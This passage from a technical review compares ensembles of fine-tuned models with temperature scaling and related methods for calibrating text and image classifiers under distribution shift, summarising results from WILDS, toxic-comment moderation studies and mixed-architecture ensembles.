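Seligmann and colleagues also fine-tuned ensembles of five convolutional networks, an older design for images, on three more WILDS datasets. The members started from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights, except for the new output layer, which started at different random values in each. In iWildCam, the task is to name the animal in a camera-trap photograph, and the test photographs come from cameras in new locations. FMoW, the satellite task, has 62 kinds of land use, and its test images come from later years. In RxRx1, the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received, and the test images come from new laboratory batches.

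| Shifted test data | Accuracy, one model → ensemble | ECE, one model → ensemble | Mean confidence, one model → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 70.8% → 75.2% | 0.140 → 0.019 | 84.8% → 76.7% |
| FMoW, worst region | 31.0% → 34.2% | 0.526 → 0.271 | 83.6% → 61.3% |
| RxRx1 | 8.3% → 12.2% | 0.262 → 0.071 | 34.5% → 18.3% |

Accuracy rose by three to four points on all three datasets. Severe overconfidence on iWildCam almost disappeared. ECE fell most in FMoW's worst region, but the ensemble was still badly overconfident there, with a mean confidence of 61% and an accuracy of 34%. Averaging lowered confidence by 8 to 22 points, compared with half a point on the text datasets, so the members of the image ensembles must have disagreed with each other far more.

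The study also includes two image tasks where the models were trained without a pretrained checkpoint, which gives a rough comparison with ordinary ensembles. On the most heavily distorted version of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 73.3% and ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.075, while mean confidence dropped by about 10 points. The image ensembles built from a shared checkpoint gained about as much. The other task, PovertyMap, is to estimate the wealth of African villages from satellite images. The correlation with the true values in urban or rural areas, whichever was lower, rose from 0.487 to 0.520. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.075, which is larger than the difference, because some countries are much harder than others. The estimates became clearly less overconfident.

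Averaging also made some image models worse calibrated, as expected when the members are not overconfident. SWAG models were already underconfident on undistorted CIFAR-10 images, with a signed ECE of +0.042, and an ensemble of them had a signed ECE of +0.099. Seligmann and colleagues therefore describe ensembles as less confident than single models but not necessarily better calibrated.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also found that ensembles of three image classifiers were better calibrated under shift than their members, including when the members were fine-tuned from large pretrained models.

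### Did the text members reach the same solution?

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that their text ensembles failed mostly because all members started close together and converged to the same solution. Near-identical members would also explain why confidence fell only slightly. But a shared checkpoint is not enough to make an ensemble fail, since the members of the image ensembles also started close together and ended up different enough to be useful.

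Convergence to the same basin doesn't explain the contrast either, since Neyshabur and colleagues found fine-tuned image models in one basin and Juneja and colleagues found BERT models in several. If a common basin were what made members redundant, one would expect the image ensembles to fail and the text ensembles to work. (Neither group studied the datasets in question, so this is only suggestive.)

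Seligmann and colleagues tried Stein variational gradient descent, which trains several copies of a model together and adds a term that pushes their weights apart. On Amazon, it reached an accuracy of 66.1% and an ECE of 0.049, both slightly better than the ordinary ensemble. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, with an interval of almost 7 points on either side. These results might suggest that closeness in the weights was not the main problem, but the method may just be a poor way to make fine-tuned members differ. On two image datasets where ordinary ensembles gained a lot, it did no better than a single model (FMoW) or slightly worse (RxRx1).

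They attribute the contrast to the task and the architecture and doubt that the training procedure was responsible. They argue that the networks received similar amounts of training, with 97,000 updates to the weights on iWildCam and 84,000 on CivilComments. (The second figure fits five passes through the data in the batches of 16 that Koh and colleagues used. The study's appendix gives three passes, which would make it about 50,000.) But the updates differed in size. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was 0.00001 on the text datasets, 0.00003 on iWildCam and 0.0001 on the other two. With the optimizer used here, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so the weights on iWildCam could move three to six times as far from the checkpoint as those on CivilComments. The image members may have differed more simply because their weights had moved further.

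Ordinary fine-tuning in this study may have changed the pretrained network too little for the ensemble members to develop differences. The variational ensembles support this explanation over one based on DistilBERT or the text tasks themselves, because their members did come to disagree despite starting from a shared checkpoint. Those members were also more accurate and more confident than the ordinary ones, as one would expect of models that had fitted the training data more closely. The explanation could be tested by fine-tuning ordinary members with larger steps until they match the WILDS baseline and then averaging them, which Seligmann and colleagues did not do.

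Two other differences between the tasks could matter. The image tasks have between 62 and 1,139 labels, which gives ensemble members many more ways to disagree than the two labels of CivilComments or the five of Amazon. In two of the three image tasks, the networks also had to adapt from everyday photographs to satellite or microscope images, a much larger change than going from general English text to online comments.

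In the worst group of CivilComments, unbalanced training data seems to be a further obstacle, separate from the checkpoint. Rebalancing the labels raised accuracy there by 13 points in the original experiments, which suggests that the members were wrong in the same direction because they learned from the same data. Even members trained from scratch would probably share much of this error. Amazon provides a clearer contrast with images because the ensemble failed to improve average accuracy there as well.

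Ensemble members trained with different methods may disagree more than members that differ only in their random seed. *Laplace Redux* (2021) built ensembles from models that Koh and colleagues had trained with different methods, including DistilBERTs on both text datasets. Across five WILDS datasets, the paper's approximation to Bayesian inference was much better calibrated than a single model and about as well calibrated as these ensembles.

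### Ten BERTs and a human moderator

Another reason to use an ensemble, besides accuracy and ECE, is to choose which comments need human review. A website might let a classifier handle most comments and send the doubtful ones to moderators, who have time for only a few. The classifier's confidence then needs to be lowest on the comments it gets wrong.

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied this arrangement with BERT-base, which is larger than DistilBERT. They trained it on comments written on Wikipedia discussion pages between 2004 and 2015, 9.6% of which are toxic. They tested it on comments from the same source and on a shifted test set, CivilComments, which contains comments from about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. About 2.5% of the comments in their version of CivilComments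 are toxic. The news comments cover other topics and contain more new words and disguised spellings. The ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten BERT models.

Their moderators were simulated and always right. For each comment with a probability p of being toxic, the uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. The moderators receive the most uncertain share α of all comments. Review efficiency is the share of these that the model would have classified wrongly, and it determines how accurate the model and the moderators are together:

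joint accuracy = model's accuracy + α × review efficiency

For example, if a model classifies 96% of comments correctly and moderators review 2% of the comments, half of which the model got wrong, joint accuracy is 97%. Sending moderators more of the comments the model got wrong raises joint accuracy even if the model's own accuracy stays the same.

An ensemble could improve this choice without changing any label. Suppose all three members give comment A a 0.20 probability of being toxic, but give comment B probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.70. The first member alone would call both comments harmless and send A to a moderator first, because 0.20 is closer to 0.5 than 0.05 is. The ensemble averages are 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B, so the ensemble would also call both harmless but would send B first. If B is toxic, the moderator now catches the error. Temperature scaling cannot do this because,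 with two labels, it doesn't change how the comments rank by uncertainty.

Kivlichan and colleagues measure the order directly with a metric they call calibration AUPRC. As moderators work down the list from the least certain comment, a curve plots review efficiency against the share of the model's errors found, and the metric is the area under that curve. It is 1 if every error comes before every correct prediction, and about equal to the error rate, here roughly 0.04, if the order is random. Despite its name, it depends only on the order of the comments, not on whether the stated probabilities are right.

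They also report AUROC, the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It is more informative than accuracy here, since a classifier that called every news comment harmless would be right 97.5% of the time. These are the results on the news comments:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Calibration AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BERT | 96.3% | 0.780 | 0.013 | 0.0246 | 0.358 |
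| Ten BERTs | 96.3% | 0.785 | 0.014 | 0.0242 | 0.348 |
| One SNGP | 96.4% | 0.770 | 0.007 | 0.0253 | 0.366 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 96.3% | 0.775 | 0.008 | 0.0248 | 0.366 |
| One BERT with dropout | 96.7% | 0.781 | 0.014 | 0.0241 | 0.371 |

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces BERT's last layer, which should make the model less certain about inputs unlike its training data. The dropout model averages ten predictions from a single trained network.

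The ensemble of ten was no better than a single BERT at identifying misclassified comments. Its calibration AUPRC was lower on the shifted data (0.348 against 0.358) and the same on Wikipedia comments (0.405). The chance that a random error is less certain than a random correct prediction rose by less than 0.001 on the shifted data. The dropout model found errors better than the ensemble did and needed only one training run. SNGP had about half the ECE of an ordinary BERT, but averaging several SNGPs did not reduce it further.

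Averaging separated toxic from harmless comments slightly better, raising the AUROC from 0.780 to 0.785. Kivlichan and colleagues also computed a joint AUROC after moderators had corrected the scores of the comments they reviewed, and ensembles consistently did best on this measure. Since the ensembles were no better at choosing comments for review, this advantage must come mostly from their scores for the unreviewed comments.

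Even the small differences may be noise. When the models were trained with a different objective, focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, a single BERT had a Brier score of 0.0377 on the news comments and the ensemble had 0.0381. Averaging probabilities can't produce a Brier score above the members' mean, so the single models and the ensemble members were probably different runs. Variation between runs would then account for a difference of at least 0.0004, which equals the ensemble's gain in the table.

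Some changes that take less compute than an ensemble had larger effects. Focal loss alone raised the AUROC of one BERT on the news comments from 0.780 to 0.801, four times the gain from ensembling ten models, but it also raised ECE to 0.197. Moderators are commonly sent the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Sending them the comments the model was least certain about instead raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points in some cases and joint AUROC by about 0.01. On Wikipedia comments, this improved joint AUROC more than any change of model did, at every review capacity that Kivlichan and colleagues tried.

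### Evidence from larger models

Seligmann and colleagues warn that the failure of their text ensembles might be limited to DistilBERT, the only transformer they tried. This is less likely because Kivlichan and colleagues also found almost no gain under shift from ensembling ten BERT models. But DistilBERT was distilled from BERT and has a similar design, so the two studies cover only closely related models, both far smaller than current language models.

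Neither experiment seems to have been repeated with a larger model in 2025 or 2026, although such a study could easily have gone unnoticed. Some recent work on CivilComments still starts from the old baseline. For example, *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) trained a DistilBERT with the original WILDS settings and corrected its probabilities separately for each demographic group. Larger models could make ensembles either more or less useful. They may need even smaller changes to learn a task, which would leave the ensemble members more alike, but they also have more capacity to fit the training data in different ways.

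## Averaging compared with temperature scaling on sentiment and inference tasks

On text classification, temperature scaling has usually reduced calibration error at least as much as averaging an ensemble's predictions, even on shifted data, and it takes far less compute. But averaging also corrects some wrong answers, which temperature scaling can't do.

### One model and one temperature

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured the calibration of single BERT and RoBERTa models on three tasks, each with a second dataset to test the models under distribution shift. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training sentences (SNLI) come from image captions, and the shifted ones (MNLI) come from many kinds of speech and writing. In the paraphrase task, the training pairs are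 questions from Quora and the shifted pairs are tweets. In the third task, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The training dataset is SWAG (unrelated to the weight-averaging method of the same name), and the shifted dataset, HellaSWAG, exploits weaknesses of pretrained models.

On test data from the training source, ECE was between 1.8% and 2.7%, and a temperature fitted on held-out examples from that source brought it down to about 1%. The same temperature did much less under shift:

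| Model, training data → test data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after scaling | Temperature used | Temperature the shifted data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI → MNLI | 73.5% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| BERT, Quora → Twitter | 87.6% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 1.34 | 2.91 |
| BERT, SWAG → HellaSWAG | 34.5% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 0.99 | 3.61 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI → MNLI | 78.8% | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.16 | 1.25 |
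| RoBERTa, Quora → Twitter | 86.7% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| RoBERTa, SWAG → HellaSWAG | 41.7% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 1.10 | 2.77 |

Scaling roughly halved the error on MNLI or did better, because the old and new data needed similar temperatures. On tweets and HellaSWAG they needed very different ones. Suppose RoBERTa gives a pair of tweets a 0.95 probability of being paraphrases. The temperature fitted on Quora lowers this to 0.89, while the one that suits tweets would lower it to 0.74. For BERT on SWAG, the fitted temperature was almost exactly 1, so it left the overconfidence on HellaSWAG alone. (Scaling also supposedly cut BERT's ECE on SWAG itself from 2.5% to 0.9%, which is hard to square with a temperature of 0.99. The published temperatures may come from a single run.)

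Accuracy on the shifted data does not reliably indicate whether a temperature fitted on the original data will still work. BERT was far more accurate on tweets than on MNLI, but the tweets needed twice the temperature that MNLI did.

Label smoothing takes just as little compute and gave better calibration under the harder shifts. It changes the training targets so that the correct label gets 0.9 instead of 1 and the other labels share the remaining 0.1. Without temperature scaling, it cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%. A model trained this way is less confident everywhere, which improves calibration on data where it would have been overconfident and worsens it where its confidence was already about right.

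Pretraining also reduces the miscalibration that an ensemble is supposed to correct. ESIM, an older network without a pretrained transformer, had an ECE of 12.8% on MNLI, compared with BERT's 7.0%. On tweets, however, their ECEs were about equal.

### Five members, ten dropout passes or one temperature

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, put ensembles into the same kind of comparison. They fine-tuned BERT and four of its successors: RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. For sentiment, they trained on 25,000 film reviews from IMDb and tested on restaurant reviews from Yelp. For inference, they reversed the direction that Desai and Durrett had used, training on 393,000 pairs from MNLI and testing on SNLI. The third pair was again SWAG and HellaSWAG. They ran six trials with different seeds and compared four methods:

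- temperature scaling, fitted on between 4,900 and 12,500 held-out examples from the training source
- Monte Carlo dropout, with ten predictions per input
- an ensemble of five models
- a variational last layer, much like the one that Seligmann and colleagues tried, with 50 predictions per input

Seligmann et al. and Kivlichan et al. both tested Monte Carlo dropout on toxic comments. For each prediction, this method randomly switches off a share of the network's internal values, often one in ten. It needs only one fine-tuning run, but ten passes take ten times the compute of an ordinary prediction.

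Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout and then the ensemble. These reductions were larger on the shifted data than on familiar data. The variational layer increased ECE, as it did for Seligmann and colleagues. The ensemble also lowered the error rate. Monte Carlo dropout and the variational layer made fewer mistakes on HellaSWAG but usually became overconfident. Xiao and colleagues recommend temperature scaling because it adds almost no compute.

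This reverses the 2019 result for networks trained from scratch, where ensembles lost less calibration on distorted images than temperature-scaled networks did. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the shared checkpoint is "possibly" responsible, because members that start from the same weights make strongly correlated errors, but they did not test this. Testing it would require measuring the correlation or comparing these ensembles with others whose members start from different checkpoints. Xiao and colleagues had five pretrained models available but used only one in each ensemble.

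The choice of shifts may be another reason. Xiao and colleagues remark that their models also predicted well on the shifted sentiment and inference data. The MNLI training data cover many genres and SNLI covers only one, so the SNLI data probably resemble some of the training data. In such cases, a temperature fitted on the training source should carry over well. The distortions in the 2019 experiments were much harsher, and Desai and Durrett found that a fitted temperature did little under harsh shifts.

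Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, studied larger shifts and found the two methods about equal. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, and took the shifted data from other datasets of the same type. For example, they trained a model on one inference dataset and tested it on another that poses the problem differently. Their ensembles had only two members. Their version of temperature scaling learned a temperature for each input instead of fixing one for all. These are averages over the tasks:

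| | ECE, familiar data | ECE, shifted data | Brier score, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5.8% | 19.3% | 0.290 |
| Ensemble of two | 6.1% | 16.6% | 0.276 |
| One model with learned temperatures | 4.4% | 16.4% | 0.275 |
| Ensemble of two with learned temperatures | 4.5% | 15.4% | 0.267 |

On in-distribution data, only temperature scaling improved calibration. On shifted data, averaging and temperature scaling each reduced calibration error by about three points, and using both reduced it by about four. The models were still badly calibrated with every method.

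An ensemble of two members is a weak test of averaging, because the expected Brier gain over the average member grows in proportion to 1 − 1/M, where M is the number of members. Five members should therefore gain 1.6 times as much as two, which would bring the Brier score on shifted data to about 0.268. That would be better than temperature scaling and about the same as combining both methods. This is only a projection, however. Xiao and colleagues used five members, and their ensemble still ranked third on ECE.

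Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal also applied a further calibrator to every method's output, again fitted on the training source. The ensemble's ECE on shifted data then fell to 14.4%, while the single model's fell only to 17.8% and that of the model with learned temperatures rose slightly, to 17.6%. Averaging therefore seems to provide some benefit under shift that recalibration on source data can't. An obvious candidate for the cause is the members' disagreement on particular inputs, which a single fixed temperature does not reflect.

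Distillation, which trains one model to imitate an ensemble's probabilities, keeps some of this benefit without running several models for every prediction. A distilled RoBERTa with a suitably chosen temperature had an ECE of 15.5% on shifted data, almost as low as that of the scaled ensemble it imitated. But its ECE on familiar data was 4.9%, and training it takes one more run than training the ensemble. The researchers estimate that the distilled models kept about 41% of the improvement from averaging and all of the improvement from temperature scaling.

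### Networks trained from scratch

If the shared checkpoint weakens text ensembles, ensembles of text networks trained from scratch should do better under shift, at least relative to their accuracy. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, come closest to this comparison. They trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read text one token at a time, and fine-tuned several versions of BERT. The tasks were to sort English voice commands by intent, find names in Danish news and label parts of speech in Finnish. The shifted data were commands of unknown types, Danish tweets, and Finnish text from sources such as hospital records and poetry. They built an ensemble of LSTMs but none of fine-tuned models, so the results bear on pretraining and only indirectly on averaging.

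The main question was whether a model is least certain about the words it gets most wrong. Kendall's τ measured this by comparing the words' ranking by uncertainty with their ranking by log loss. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Danish news → tweets | Finnish, familiar → shifted |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.50 → 0.47 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
| Ensemble of LSTMs | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
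| BERT with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.42 → 0.17 | 0.14 → 0.08 |
| BERT with DDU | 0.56 → 0.25 | 0.39 → 0.26 |

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) adds a statistical model of the network's internal features, which should show when an input is unusual.

Ulmer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models give better uncertainty estimates on familiar data, but that LSTMs give more reliable ones under shift. The Danish figures support this, though the test set contains only 109 tweets. The Finnish figures give it little support, because the BERT with DDU still had the highest score on the shifted text. The LSTM ensemble had lower calibration error, measured with a variant of ECE, than these two BERTs on tweets (0.13, against 0.21 and 0.22), but slightly higher error than the BERT with dropout on shifted Finnish (0.21 against 0.18).

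The ensemble of LSTMs was also surprisingly accurate on tweets, where it labelled 94% of the words correctly, compared with 89% for both BERTs. On shifted Finnish it was less accurate than the BERTs (75% against 81%). Averaging seems to have improved the LSTMs' accuracy more than the ranking of their uncertainties, which was about the same as for a single LSTM.

Ulmer and colleagues found that more training data made fine-tuned transformers' uncertainty estimates worse under shift. They trained models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 Danish sentences, and the models' uncertainty on tweets matched their losses best after training on 1,000. The effect was weaker for LSTMs. They speculate that fine-tuning gradually erases features from pretraining that would have marked an input as unfamiliar. If so, ensemble members that start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data would lose much the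 same features, and averaging could not restore them. However, they did not examine the features, and the LSTMs differ from the transformers in architecture as well as pretraining.

### Ensembles with little training data

The amount of training data also affects how much averaging helps. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on three datasets, using either the full training set or a tenth of it (about 500 to 900 examples). TREC sorts questions into six types, SST-2 film reviews into positive and negative, and 20 Newsgroups posts into twenty topics. The ensembles had up to five members and were tested only on data from the same source as their training data.

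| ECE | One model | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | One model with a changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, a tenth of the data | 4.1% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| TREC, all | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| SST-2, a tenth of the data | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| SST-2, all | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups, a tenth of the data | 11.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups, all | 9.5% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

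The ensemble reduced calibration error by about a third with little data and by between 13% and 25% with all the data. For BERT, the reductions were about 30% and 20%, respectively. Accuracy gains also shrank with more data on two of the datasets. On 20 Newsgroups, the gain fell from 1.5 points with a tenth of the data to 0.8 with all of it, and on TREC, a one-point gain disappeared.

These improvements came from members that share a checkpoint, so such members are not always too alike to be worth averaging. Kim and colleagues also found that members disagreed less when trained on the full data. They attribute this to overfitting, since members that fit the same examples too closely make similar predictions. But more data also made every member more accurate, and models that make fewer mistakes have fewer chances to disagree, so higher accuracy could explain some or all of the drop.

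Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the ensemble in every row, the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues chose the dropout rate that gave the best accuracy, from a range as low as 1%, and averaged at most five predictions, whereas Xiao and colleagues kept each model's default rate and averaged ten. A low rate makes the predictions nearly identical, which may explain the weak results.

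The last column of the table shows a single RoBERTa trained on the Brier score instead of log loss, with a small reward for spreading out its probabilities. Its ECE was lower than the ensemble's in four of the six cases and nearly the same in a fifth. It lost up to a point of accuracy on the reduced datasets, where the ensemble gained some. Kim and colleagues did not test temperature scaling, which might have done as well as the changed loss.

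They then combined the changed loss with mixup, which blends training examples, and averaged several models trained this way. On the full 20 Newsgroups data, averaging lowered ECE from 5.1% to 3.7%. On TREC, averaging raised ECE from 2.0% to 2.8%, and from 2.2% to 3.2% with a tenth of the data. Because the training discourages overconfidence, the individual models may already have been close to well calibrated on TREC, in which case averaging would have made them underconfident.

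### Fitting the temperature before or after averaging

A developer who wants to use both methods can either calibrate each member and then average, or choose a temperature that makes the averaged prediction as good as possible. The second option should work better on familiar data, because calibrated members that disagree produce an underconfident average. In the earlier example, the average of calibrated members was right 82% of the time with 76% confidence. If there are two labels and every averaged prediction has that confidence, a temperature of 0.76 raises confidence to 82%. Fitting a separate temperature to each member would change nothing, since the members are already calibrated and their temperatures would all be 1.

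Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this on four tasks, with networks trained from scratch and test data from the training source. When they held out 5% of the data to fit temperatures, the ensembles had the following ECE:

| Task and number of members | No temperature | One temperature per member | One temperature for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 4 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
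| News articles, 8 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Chemical compounds, 4 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Forest types, 8 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On three of the tasks, calibrating the members separately left the ensemble worse calibrated than no scaling, and on the news articles it doubled the calibration error. Using a joint temperature improved calibration modestly over the unscaled ensemble on two of the three tasks, but worsened it on the chemical compounds task.

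Whether the temperature is applied before or after averaging matters much less than what it is chosen to minimise. Fredsgaard and Schmidt divided every member's logits by the same temperature before averaging, and chose the temperature that minimised the log loss of the average. In a smaller check with one seed, they applied the temperature after averaging and got nearly identical results. Averaging first has the small practical advantage that the temperature can never change the ensemble's answer.

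Fitting the joint temperature on only 50 or 100 held-out images from CIFAR-10 raised the ensemble's mean log loss from 0.13 to 0.54 and 1.05, respectively, with large differences between runs. This was probably because some ensembles classified every held-out image correctly, which pushes the fitted temperature towards zero. The problem disappeared with 250 images.

The case for a joint temperature is weaker under shift, because correcting underconfidence on familiar data also raises confidence on unfamiliar data. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal's results are consistent with this. They calibrated each member before averaging, the order that Fredsgaard and Schmidt advise against. Their ensemble's calibration error was no lower than a single scaled model's on familiar data (4.5% against 4.4%), but it was one percentage point lower on shifted data (15.4% against 16.4%). They did not test a joint temperature,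 so it is unclear whether one would have removed this advantage.

Whether averaging or scaling comes first, a temperature fitted to the old data cannot be made right for the new data. BERT needed a temperature of 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, which are too far apart for either order to fix. A developer who can label a few hundred examples from the new source could refit the temperature on them. If calibration is the only goal, that is probably a better use of effort than training four more members.

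## Text ensembles whose members are different models

A developer could fine-tune BERT, GPT-2 and T5 for the same task and average their predictions, instead of fine-tuning one pretrained model several times as Xiao and colleagues did. These models have different checkpoints, architectures and pretraining text, so they should make the same mistakes less often than copies of one model would. Researchers have tried a smaller change with reward models, varying only the pretraining seed. But different models are rarely equally good, and a weak one can make the average prediction worse than the best member's.

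### How weak a useful member can be

The earlier formula for correlated errors assumed equally good members. Suppose instead that the errors of model A have a standard deviation of 1, those of model B have a standard deviation of s, and the two have correlation ρ. If B gets weight w and A gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − w)² + w²s² + 2w(1 − w)ρs

Compared with using A alone, adding B changes the squared error as follows:

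| Model B | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| As good as A, correlation 0.9 | −5% | −5% |
| As good as A, correlation 0.5 | −25% | −25% |
| Errors 1.5 times as large, correlation 0.5 | +19% | −4% |

With equal weights, B helps only if ρ is below (3 − s²)/(2s). If B's errors are more than about 1.7 times as large as A's, B does harm even when the two models' errors are uncorrelated. With the best weights, B helps whenever ρ is below 1/s, but a much weaker model adds little. The best weights also depend on the models' errors on the test data, which a developer can't measure in advance if the data come from a new source.

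### Five kinds of fine-tuned model

Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024), in *Ensembling Finetuned Language Models for Text Classification*, fine-tuned GPT-2, BERT, ALBERT, BART and T5, which range from 17 million to 770 million weights. They trained LoRA adapters with five learning rates and five adapter sizes for each model, which gave up to 125 runs per dataset. They then compared several ways of choosing which runs to average:

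- random: pick 5 or 50 runs at random
- top: take the 5 or 50 runs that do best on held-out data
- greedy: keep adding whichever run most improves the ensemble on held-out data, up to 5 or 50
- plain average: give every run the same weight

These are the error rates after training on the full datasets. The last column counts the datasets on which each method had a lower log loss than the best single model, which was also chosen on held-out data.

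| | DBpedia | News | SetFit | SST-2 | Tweets | IMDb | Lower log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.77% | 4.62% | 18.98% | 3.96% | 20.12% | 3.62% | |
| Random 5 | 1.39% | 5.74% | 23.83% | 5.42% | 19.25% | 5.07% | 0 of 6 |
| Random 50 | 1.10% | 5.58% | 19.65% | 5.29% | 18.98% | 3.87% | 2 of 6 |
| Plain average | 0.87% | 5.33% | 18.96% | 4.44% | 18.89% | 3.92% | 4 of 6 |
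| Top 5 | 0.76% | 4.55% | 18.46% | 3.59% | 19.21% | 3.28% | 6 of 6 |
| Top 50 | 1.10% | 5.25% | 19.89% | 4.11% | 18.85% | 3.70% | 6 of 6 |
| Greedy 5 | 0.74% | 4.59% | 18.46% | 3.77% | 19.53% | 3.21% | 6 of 6 |
| Greedy 50 | 0.75% | 4.59% | 18.43% | 3.76% | 18.72% | 3.21% | 6 of 6 |

In Pineda Arango and colleagues' results, the plain average made more mistakes than the best single model on four of the six datasets, and averaging the top 50 runs made more on five, although they write that every method except random selection consistently beat the best single model. The greedy ensemble of 50 was more accurate than the best model on all six, but only by 0.02 to 1.4 percentage points. Its log loss fell much more, by 23% to 43%.

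The pool included runs with learning rates poorly suited to the task, and including them in an average could greatly increase its error. When the models trained on only a tenth of DBpedia, the best single model had a test error of 0.85%, while an ensemble of five random runs had an error of 31.6%. With 50 random runs, the error was 0.82%. Across the six reduced datasets, the plain average had a higher error than the best single model on five, while the greedy ensemble of 50 had a lower error than the best single model on all six.

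Each test set in this experiment came from the same source as its training set, so the results do not show that mixed ensembles are robust to distribution shift. The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing architectures, because Pineda Arango and colleagues did not compare their ensembles with ones built from a single kind of model. Some of the gain may come from varying the learning rate or from having 125 runs to choose from. On the full DBpedia and SetFit datasets, each pool held only 25 runs, as many as one model provides, and GPT-2 was the best model on both, so those pools may have contained only GPT-2 runs. If they did, the greedy ensemble's 28% and 35% reductions in log loss there mean that combining models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can help a lot when their training settings differ.

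### Models that fail on different inputs

A mixed ensemble is most useful if each member is strong where the other is weak. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, give a clear example with images. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, can classify an image without fine-tuning by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". This is called zero-shot classification. Wortsman and colleagues combined the zero-shot model with a copy whose last layer they had fine-tuned on ImageNet, giving equal weight to each model's raw scores:

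| | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned last layer | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Average of the two | 83.7% | 75.9% |

The shifted sets include sketches, paintings and objects in unusual scenes. The average of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models beat both on these sets but scored 1.5 points below the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. The two models disagreed, with one of them right, more often than two classifiers trained on different halves of ImageNet. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, as measured by the gap between its top two scores, and the zero-shot model was more confident on the shifted images. When they disagreed, the average therefore tended to follow the model that was better on that kind of image.

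Something similar seems to hold for language models that generate text. Updating only a small part of a pretrained model often works better on unfamiliar data than updating all of it, but worse on familiar data. In *Ensembles and Cocktails*, Hewitt, Li and colleagues (2021) report that an ensemble of one partly updated model and one fully updated model did well on both kinds of data.

### Calibrating two unlike models before averaging them

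An average can't follow the better model if the worse one is far too confident. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, therefore calibrate the members first. They start with a standard model and a robust one, which someone has trained to do better under shift, usually at some cost on familiar data. Their method has three steps:

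1. Take 500 held-out examples from the training source.
2. Give each model its own temperature, chosen so that its mean confidence on these examples equals its accuracy.
3. Average the two models' probabilities.

If the standard model gives label A a probability of 0.99 and the robust model gives label B a probability of 0.70, their average gives A about 0.65, so the ensemble predicts A. If the standard model is overconfident and its calibrated probability for A is 0.60, the average gives B 0.55, so the ensemble predicts B.

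This looks like the practice that left ensembles underconfident in the experiments of Wu and Gales and of Fredsgaard and Schmidt. Their ensemble members differed mainly in their random seeds, so all of them were miscalibrated to about the same degree and none could dominate the others. Two unlike models can be miscalibrated to very different degrees. Kumar and colleagues also calibrate for a different purpose, which is to get more answers right. They do not report the ensemble's calibration error, and the averaged probabilities may well be underconfident on familiar data. (The well-calibrated image ensembles in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* did draw their members at random from a mixed pool.)

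Kumar and colleagues also explain when the average should beat both models. They assume that the standard model relies on a shortcut, that the robust model relies on features that work everywhere, and that the two models' outputs are independent once the correct label is known. If both are calibrated and all labels are equally common, then

P(label | both outputs) ∝ P(label | output 1) × P(label | output 2)

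Multiplying the probabilities, which picks the same label as geometric pooling, is then the most accurate way to combine the two on familiar data. On shifted data the result depends on what happens to the shortcut:

- If the shortcut disappears, the standard model has no preference and the robust model decides.
- If both models' signals weaken equally, the combination is still the best possible.
- If the shortcut reverses, so that it now points to the wrong label, the standard model misleads the ensemble, and accuracy falls between that of the two members.

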